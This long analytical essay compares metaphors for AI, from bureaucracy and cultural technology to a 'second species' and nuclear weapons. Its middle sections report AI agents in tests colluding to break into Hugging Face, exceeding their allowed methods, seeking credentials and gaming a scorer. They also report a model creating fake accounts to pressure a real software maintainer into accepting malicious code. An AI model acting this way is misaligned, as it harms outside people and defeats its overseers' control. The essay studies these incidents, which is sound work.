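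Farrell and Shalizi object that a bureaucracy has to choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. A computer can maximize a number, but first somebody has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. This is a strong argument against expecting AI to make government objective. It doesn't show that AI would choose worse than officials, because officials have no formula either. A better reason to leave such choices to people is probably that voters can hold them responsible.

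Their next objection is that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which can mean accepting worse results in unusual cases. If 95% of applications for a benefit are routine, a model could do well on average while handling the unusual 5% badly.

| System | Routine cases decided correctly | Unusual cases decided correctly | All cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
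| B | 96% | 90% | 95.7% |

A developer who looks only at the average will choose system A, even though it gets four times as many unusual cases wrong. An official facing an unusual case can stop and reconsider what the rule is for, while a model may apply the usual category with high confidence.

A better model could outperform both systems and human officials. AI doesn't always fail at what is new, since nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before AI did. But Lean could reject an invalid step in that proof, and no similar tool exists to catch a wrongly refused benefit.

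Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI would give leaders the control they hope for. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the statistics. If the leaders relied on a language model's reports instead, officials could tailor the documents fed into the model. Farrell and Shalizi make only a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy with AI will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope. They see good uses for AI, such as translating between the jargons of the US armed services, which can cause serious coordination failures.

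### Who is represented, who has access and what happens to the sources

When a chatbot writes a cover letter, treating AI as a worker raises the policy questions of whose job it took and what that person will do now. Treating AI as a cultural technology also raises the questions of whose letters the chatbot was trained on, who owns it, and whether everyone's letters will start to sound the same.

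Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that people in privileged positions write a disproportionate share of language models' training data and that protest movements the media ignored may be missing altogether. They used the term "value-lock" for the risk that large models, which are too expensive to retrain often, preserve views that society has moved away from. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes how this could compound as models reproduce today's norms around the world and their output becomes training data for later models, but it leaves open whether culture will become less diverse as a result. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another, which might counteract any loss of diversity.

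People may find it hard to object to categories they can't see. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Someone an AI system treats unfairly could have even more trouble, because researchers often can't identify the categories a model uses internally.

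Control over access matters because a few companies own the most capable models and can decide which topics those models cover. Chinese developers, for example, train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Farrell and Shalizi expect power to be less centralized if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones. Cheaper AI is mainly a threat to wages in the workforce framing, but as a cultural technology it also makes people less dependent on a few companies.

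The people whose writing AI learns from need an income. Writers and publishers depend on each other, but each profits when the other's work is cheap. Farrell and colleagues think AI makes this old conflict worse because it processes so much material at once and has so few owners. If people read a chatbot's summary instead of the local newspaper, the newspaper may no longer be able to pay its reporters, which would leave later models with less news to learn from. Wage insurance could help a reporter who loses their job, but it wouldn't pay for the lost reporting. Organizations could lose knowledge in a similar way. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that indiscriminate use of AI could erode individuals' knowledge, and with it the checks on information that organizations need.

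People eventually built institutions that limited the damage from earlier technologies of this kind, such as libel law and peer review for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues stress that this took sustained effort. For AI, one early dispute is over disclosure. With access to both a model and its training data, researchers can trace some outputs to particular texts, which might help governments decide whom companies should pay. California passed a law requiring companies to disclose information about their training data, and Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Knight Institute urged a federal appeals court to reject xAI's challenge, according to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted a stricter rule, under which developers would collect only as much data as they could thoroughly document.

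## A new species, an alien or something grown: AI as an agent with its own aims

People who call AI a new species expect it to have its own aims, and they fear that it could treat humans as humans have treated other animals. Those who compare it to a library or a market assume instead that it serves its users' aims.

### The second species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this fear the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide. The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed a similar idea into the "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). It has roughly four premises.

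1. People control the Earth because of their intelligence.
2. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
3. AI will have aims of its own and act on them.
4. Those aims may conflict with what people want.

If all four are true, people could lose control of their future. Amodei's warning about a hostile country of geniuses relies on much the same reasoning.

Individual brainpower doesn't explain human control very well, because for most of the past 300,000 years people had much the same brains as today but lived in small bands that controlled very little. They gained control by accumulating knowledge and cooperating in larger groups. AI could be good at both, which probably strengthens the argument. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a talk by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, says that copies of an AI can share knowledge instantly. But an AI could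 be smarter than any person and still lack the factories, allies and institutions that people have. AI has already overtaken most mathematicians at proving theorems, but there is much less evidence that it can run a factory or plan years ahead.

Gorillas also did not design humans. Russell points out that their ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, but they had no say in what humans would want. AI developers choose how to train a model. They also test it and can retrain it or shut it down. By Bartha's test, this is a critical difference if it gives people real control over an AI's aims. Russell relies on this difference when he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and that stay uncertain about what those preferences are. That uncertainty gives them a reason to ask questions and to let people switch them off.

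A conflict of aims doesn't require hostility. Farmers cleared gorillas' forests because they wanted the land. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 since the 1980s because other people decided to protect them. The recovery still fits Russell's point, because the gorillas had no say in that decision.

The word "species" also suggests that AIs would side with one another against humans. Animals of the same species share ancestors and can have offspring together. AI models have no genes to pass on, and two models' aims could conflict with each other as much as with any person's.

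### Aliens, masks, tiger cubs and mothers

Calling AI an alien mind warns against assuming that it thinks as people do. Models that solve famous mathematical problems, for example, still fail at some office tasks that take a person minutes. But unlike an alien, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be more familiar than the word "alien" implies.

A popular internet drawing from late 2022 shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster represents the model produced by training on internet text, and the mask represents the later training that makes it polite. The drawing implies that the politeness is superficial and that the model underneath has settled aims, but the second idea doesn't follow from the first.

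Hinton has used several images of unequal strength. He compares current AI to a cute tiger cub to suggest that something harmless now may not stay so, though a tiger inherits its aggression, while people decide how to train an AI. In November 2026 he compared supervising a much more intelligent system to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The year before, he had offered the more hopeful comparison of a baby controlling its mother, which he said was the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

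The mother analogy is useful because it shows that an AI would have to care about people for them to be safe. Evolution gave mothers instincts that make a baby's crying hard to ignore, but nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equally dependable.

### Grown by training, as evolution "grew" people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI rather than craft it. Programmers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of parameters that determine what the model does. An engineer can look at a bridge's plans to find out why it has a certain beam, but an AI developer has only the parameters, which are very hard to interpret. The comparison to growing weakens the reply that people design AI, whereas gorillas didn't design humans. The reply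 still has some force, because farmers and dog breeders have a lot of control over what they grow or breed.

The long dispute over comparing AI training to evolution is about how much control developers have over an AI's aims. Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies of themselves, and training adjusts a model's parameters toward whatever scores well. In both cases, a blind process improves a measure of success, and the result may have aims that only happened to go along with that measure. People evolved to want sex because it led to children, but many now use contraception. By analogy, an AI trained to be helpful might come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019).

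The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), that evolution works much less directly than training. Natural selection can change only genes. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information (three billion letters at two bits each), while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit per connection would take more than 12 terabytes. Genes can therefore specify little more than how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and people acquire most of their particular aims during their lives, when natural selection can't correct them. Training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behavior. If a model does something its developers dislike, they can add examples and train it again the same week.

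This is a good reason not to expect an AI's aims to be as far from its developers' intentions as human aims are from spreading genes. Dog breeding, in which people select for behavior they can see, is probably a closer comparison. But the objection doesn't address everything that went wrong in the human case. Contraception separated sex from reproduction because it was new to evolution, and a model in use will also meet situations that its training never included. Direct selection can also cause problems because it strengthens whatever the grader rewards. If that includes successful cheating, training will make the model better at cheating.

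### What OpenAI's agents were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents doing, on a large scale, something nobody asked for. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test. The test's developers estimated that about 30–40% of its target programs were accidentally impossible to attack in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board.

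Models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR used this text to study why agents joined the attack. It had AI tools sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the automated scorer | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
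| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. But OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had found within hours.

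Calling these agents tools explains little of this behavior. When a calculator can't solve a problem, it shows an error and a person has to decide what to do next. These agents had instructions about which method to use, but they set that limit aside, divided up the work and gave one another orders. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

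The agents' conduct supports only part of the second species argument. Hinton expects AI to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving itself. Two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted credentials or infrastructure, a modest kind of power. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. Most of those who did so had little time left or thought they had already failed. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents apparently valued survival only as a way to get a passing score.

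Of these details, the agents' loyalty to "peers" best fits the word "species". None of them alerted a human, and METR's search found at most six that considered it. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, so they may have been applying a habit from training to a group they were never supposed to find. They also observed some limits. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

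METR's account of motive is preliminary. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading picture of the agents.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Agents in another July test did try to manipulate a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, so only one was among the 79 runs of other models.

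In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had described the people involved as "personas" planted for the exercise, so it might have misunderstood the situation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation for AISI. The researchers replayed the episode in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked, and it still did so in every sample after 16 edits. When they also added a section instructing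 it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A misunderstanding therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model doesn't seem to have been set on harming anyone either, since a plain prohibition stopped it 88% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught it to judge such actions correctly when asked, but not to apply that judgment during a long, difficult task. This also counts against the shoggoth drawing, because the polite answers and the attack may both result from uneven training, with neither showing what the model is really like.

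Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. That reason is less reassuring than concern for the maintainer would be.

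### Test-takers gaming a score

Both incidents have a more mundane explanation, in which the agents resemble students who will do anything to pass. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by METR's Ajeya Cotra, calls that break-in a major warning shot. A comment under the post suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that.

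Training could produce such behavior without anyone intending it. Suppose a task is impossible to do honestly and the grader misses one cheat in fifty. Cheating then earns an average of 0.02 points out of 1, while honest attempts earn nothing. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a similar account at the Hinton Lectures. Field reports that Christiano and Hinton said training rewards AI for a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was the Mythos 5 case. The maintainer was an obstacle, so the AI looked for a way around them, including "sock puppets", fake accounts that one person uses to pose as several.

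The comparison with test-takers gives AI a simple motive, but in the same lecture Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A system that treats people as obstacles to a score can be dangerous without hating them or wanting to rule them, just as a farmer can be dangerous to gorillas. Test-takers also behave differently when someone is watching. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

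Better graders should fix the problem if it is only that AIs game their scores, but an AI with settled aims of its own might just learn to hide them from better graders. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Hinton's five-year-old illustrates the difficulty well. A child can tell whether an adult is being nice but can't check the adult's tax return, and a grader who can't check an AI's work similarly has to reward work that looks right.

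The deflationary reading doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. They may have been following a trained habit of teamwork, as METR's source suggested, but that explanation still involves a group with a shared project, which is much more than a student cheating on an exam.

### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Several of these descriptions use words that normally apply to people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned about such words in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), calling them "wishful mnemonics". She borrowed the term from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "understand". Such names can convince the public, and the researchers themselves, that a program has an ability it lacks. The name of a benchmark such as "reading comprehension" can mislead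 people in the same way, since a program can do well on it without comprehending much.

People readily attribute minds to things. Freire and colleagues describe a classic psychology experiment in which people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues call a similar effect with text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. An OpenAI agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" A person might write the same, but the agent learned from people's writing, so the phrase is poor evidence that it felt anything.

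A retelling can also introduce minds that weren't in the original account. Järviniemi and colleagues describe fake accounts that Mythos 5 created, but Field describes them as "a second agent" working with the first. Christiano's own image of a sock puppet was more accurate, because a sock puppet has no mind apart from its wearer's.

Refusing all such language can also mislead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when that is the best way to predict what it will do. We could predict most of what happened at Hugging Face, including the agents' interest in tampering with records, by assuming that they were trying to satisfy the scorer, but almost none of it by assuming that the software malfunctioned. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that chatbots are best understood as playing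 characters, and warns that an AI playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really wants to.

Describing behavior in this way doesn't require a view about consciousness. Psychologists distinguish *agency*, such as planning and self-control, from *experience*, such as pain, and the incidents are evidence only about agency. AISI called Mythos 5's errors "motivated reasoning", a psychological-sounding term for a pattern the researchers could count. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

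Which goal people attribute to an AI matters more than whether they describe it as having goals, because different goals call for different precautions. If OpenAI had assumed that its agents wanted to survive, it might have concentrated on keeping them from resisting shutdown. METR's findings instead suggest removing impossible tasks and watching for communication between agents.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply a similar argument to government. They want policymakers to treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and businesses, because those systems make important decisions with little human involvement. They are describing what AI does and explicitly don't attribute personhood to it. The title refers to the gorilla in the room that nobody mentions, not to Russell's gorilla.

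Some of their examples are weak. When software turns down a loan, the bank has chosen to use that software and can stop. The July agents fit the description better, since neither OpenAI nor AISI chose the targets. But OpenAI ran the impossible tasks and AISI left the internet connection on, and describing the AI as the main actor could draw attention away from those decisions. The incidents don't require the law to give AI a status of its own, and whether it ever should is a separate question.

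## Nuclear weapons and the international control of AI

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory but not a rival's. People who want rules that cover both often look to nuclear arms control as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons without trusting each other.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas.

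1. Early governance: how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology before and just after the first bomb
2. Security strategy: how rival powers can compete without going to war
3. International institutions: which bodies could set rules and check that countries follow them
4. Domestic safety: how regulators supervise dangerous facilities such as nuclear power plants

Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can help even where the two technologies differ. People can borrow concepts from the comparison, such as deterrence, and use it to recognize policies that probably won't work. It also leads people to take a wider range of ideas seriously. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr asked Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, so a similar proposal for AI has a respectable precedent.

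Those three uses require only a loose similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. Copying a nuclear policy requires more, because by Bartha's test whatever made the policy work for nuclear weapons must also be present with AI. Hatz's review included only works that draw on nuclear history, so it can't show whether another comparison would have been a better source of the same lessons.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on attempts at control |
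|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses | Mainly power and medicine | Most of the economy | Strict limits cost far more |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Treaties must reach firms as well as states |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A model is a file | One theft or leak can spread it widely |
| Proof of danger | Hiroshima | Incidents that people interpret differently | Governments disagree about the threat |

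The last difference may matter most for diplomacy. After August 1945, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did, but people disagreed about what it meant when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", while others saw software trying too hard to pass a test.

### Races with and without a finish line

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If that is true, a country should slow its rival's progress as well as speed up its own, so describing AI development as a race supports export controls. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before Trump met President Xi Jinping in November.

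People who want restraint also describe the United States and China as racing to develop AI. Trump expects a prize at the end of the race, but analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that it could take all of humanity "off a cliff".

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AI race: the other side could win, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. A country that stayed ahead could still suffer a war or lose control of its own AI. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help create one.

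Hatz reports that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accept it for military uses of AI. Trump's slogan assumes that the first country to reach some level of AI gets a lasting advantage. Cold War history doesn't support that assumption, because the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads in a race that had no endpoint and that neither won.

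During the Cold War, each side could at least estimate the other's planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, so two governments could both believe they were ahead and risk a confrontation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on factors such as the winner's advantage and the harm from an uncontrolled system. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to a country, that it has an even chance of winning if nobody loses control, and that losing control is worth −1,000. Racing is then worth about 40 on average if the chance of losing control is 1%, and −55 if it is 10%. The decision depends on a probability nobody knows, and calling the competition a race leaves that probability out. A country that stops alone still faces the danger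 from its rival's AI, so the argument supports an agreement more than a unilateral halt.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. The name suggests a secret government effort with a clear goal, but most of the people and computers the program would need are at companies that sell AI to the public. The physicists of 1945 could test whether their bomb worked, but definitions of AGI vary so much that the staff of such a program might not agree on when they had finished.

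The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied this spying and concluded that equally tight security would not stop the key ideas behind AI from leaking. Rival teams would stay close behind, so a country could not count on a long lead in which to make its AI safe. Other scholars in the review add that secrecy damages deliberation inside a program and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

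The comparison with nuclear weapons probably overstates how long secrecy would delay the spread of AI. Soviet spies obtained bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it didn't test its first bomb until 1949. Someone who stole a finished AI model could start using it as soon as they had enough chips to run it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand over their nuclear technology to an international organization that would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz also lists growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics among the causes of the plan's failure.

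Some scholars conclude from this history that a rival won't accept a plan that locks in another country's lead. That is a problem for Amodei's hope that democracies will negotiate global rules for AI from the stronger position. Chinese officials could object to such rules for the same reason Soviet officials objected in 1946.

The superpowers later agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable deal on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

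In one respect, the present resembles the later period more than 1946. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, whereas Wildeford and his coauthor Oscar Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Such a small gap could make a deal look fairer to both countries. However, in a model of technology races described in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. We also can't tell which condition is essential from one failed plan with at least five suggested causes.

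### An IAEA or a CERN for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Others prefer something like CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly fund research. Maas warns in LawAI's *AI is Like…* that such comparisons carry hidden assumptions about which of AI's problems need global governance and whether a new organization is feasible. The IAEA comparison suggests that the main problem is cheating, whereas the CERN comparison suggests that it is a shortage of shared research.

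An IAEA inspector can measure a stock of uranium and compare it with the records. A datacenter inspector can count the chips, but the count doesn't show whether they are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress such limits. Software changes faster than institutions, private companies do much of the AI development, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

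Some researchers are more hopeful. Baker, also in the review, studied how countries verified nuclear arms control and thinks the difficulties with AI might become manageable if inspectors focus on hardware and engineers develop the methods early. Many others would combine functions from several organizations instead of copying one.

A joint AI laboratory modeled on CERN would avoid the inspection problem, but its members would have to decide who could use any powerful model it trained. CERN's physicists can publish what they learn about particles, whereas publishing such a model might arm the people the members feared most.

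### Chips as enriched uranium

Governments can control advanced chips more easily than algorithms, because chips are physical and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Proposals to limit AI through chips therefore follow the same logic as controls on enriched uranium. One such proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program. Under it, member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly restrict what outsiders could buy.

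Under Bartha's test, the nuclear comparison holds in one important respect and fails in at least three others. Uranium controls work because enriched uranium is hard to make and a bomb needs either it or plutonium. Chips are also hard to make, and anyone training a leading model needs them.

- Detection. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find hidden ones harder to detect.
- Civilian use. Power plants usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use about 90%, so inspectors can tell the two apart. A chip has no such number.
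- Copying. Once someone releases a trained model, other people can run it with far fewer chips than its training took.

The hardware needed for a given ability also keeps shrinking. If algorithms keep improving by about 200% a year, the rate in the retrospective on Cotra's forecast, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has fallen far more slowly since 1945. Chip controls are therefore better suited to slowing a rival's most advanced work than to keeping any particular ability rare.

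Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to nonproliferation, argue in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments might have to rebuild AI nonproliferation every few years. They did not have to do this with nuclear nonproliferation, though it took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a counterpart for AI, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on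 datacenters.

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is mostly in the name. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the value V that a successful nuclear first strike must have before it is worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. V is how much a successful strike must gain the attacker for the strike to break even. If I is 1 and D is 100, V is 102 when π is 50% but 10,000 when π is 1%. An arsenal that can survive a first strike therefore deters one. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, no such retaliation is possible, because the winner would dominate everyone else.

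Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say MAIM depends on preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is more accurate but less comforting, because those efforts have included bombing.

Whether the threat of preemption deters a country from racing depends on how likely sabotage is to work. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability q and destroys the country's project, worth C, while an undisturbed project brings a gain of V. Racing breaks even when q = V / (V + C). If the gain from superintelligence is 1,000 times C, sabotage must succeed 99.9% of the time to deter racing. Researchers at RAND raise a simpler objection: a country that halts its program also loses it, so it loses little more by continuing until someone destroys the program.

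Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push a country toward safer ones, and protecting a project from sabotage would take money and time. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could delay superintelligence, but nuclear deterrence has achieved much more than delay.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Most concern whether rivals can see progress, whether they know which step would bring a response, and whether they believe the threat.

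AI meets the first of these only in part, because large datacenters are hard to hide but better algorithms can't be seen in satellite photographs. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 partly because it needed so little hardware. A government that misreads its rival could attack a harmless cloud service or overlook a real breakthrough. A foreign spy would probably know less than METR, which could give only a wide range for how much progress at Anthropic had sped up.

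The threshold for an attack is even harder to set. Hendrycks has suggested a threshold of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this comes dangerously late, and that automation arrives in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague thresholds can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and there may be no equally noticeable moment when that research stops needing people.

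MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security and to hardware supply chains so fragile that a powerful country could block them for months or years. That might be long enough to make a rival negotiate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, and few governments could credibly threaten those against a nuclear power.

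MAIM therefore requires countries to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed, but American security experts want American projects better protected. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear deterrence posture a significant gap in American strategy. It recommends threatening sanctions and other penalties against any state that steals American models or attacks AI infrastructure, which would discourage the sabotage MAIM relies on.

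Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that fear of a rival's superintelligence would tempt governments into sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. MIRI agrees that states can't be expected to do nothing. It would move the threshold earlier, to something inspectors can see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in datacenters, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

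### Hotlines, guardrails and human control in 2026

American and Chinese officials came close to comparing AI to nuclear weapons in September, when Xi visited Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for AI in general, so an "SI incident" need not involve a machine smarter than people.

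The article that quotes the Chinese version compares the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline, but neither of the official passages it quotes makes that comparison. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees a closer parallel in China's statement that "AI must be kept under human control". In 2024 the two countries had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 commitment covered one decision, which a government can reserve for a person. Keeping all AI under human control is a much broader commitment, and nobody yet knows how to verify it.

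Lonergan doesn't consider the September measures arms control, because they limit neither country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. They are closer to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to make accidental escalation less likely. This seems right, and the channel could meet that standard, but the two countries would still need to agree on what to report. An AI incident is less clear-cut than a missile launch, and could be anything from a false tip on a police website to a break-in by hundreds of agents.

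The two leaders also differed on how much to restrict AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. By the time they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they could agree on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement, Voice of America reported in November in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*

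The road-safety metaphor of "guardrails" probably suits both governments. A guardrail keeps a car on the road without making the driver slow down, so a leader can promise guardrails and still try to win a race.

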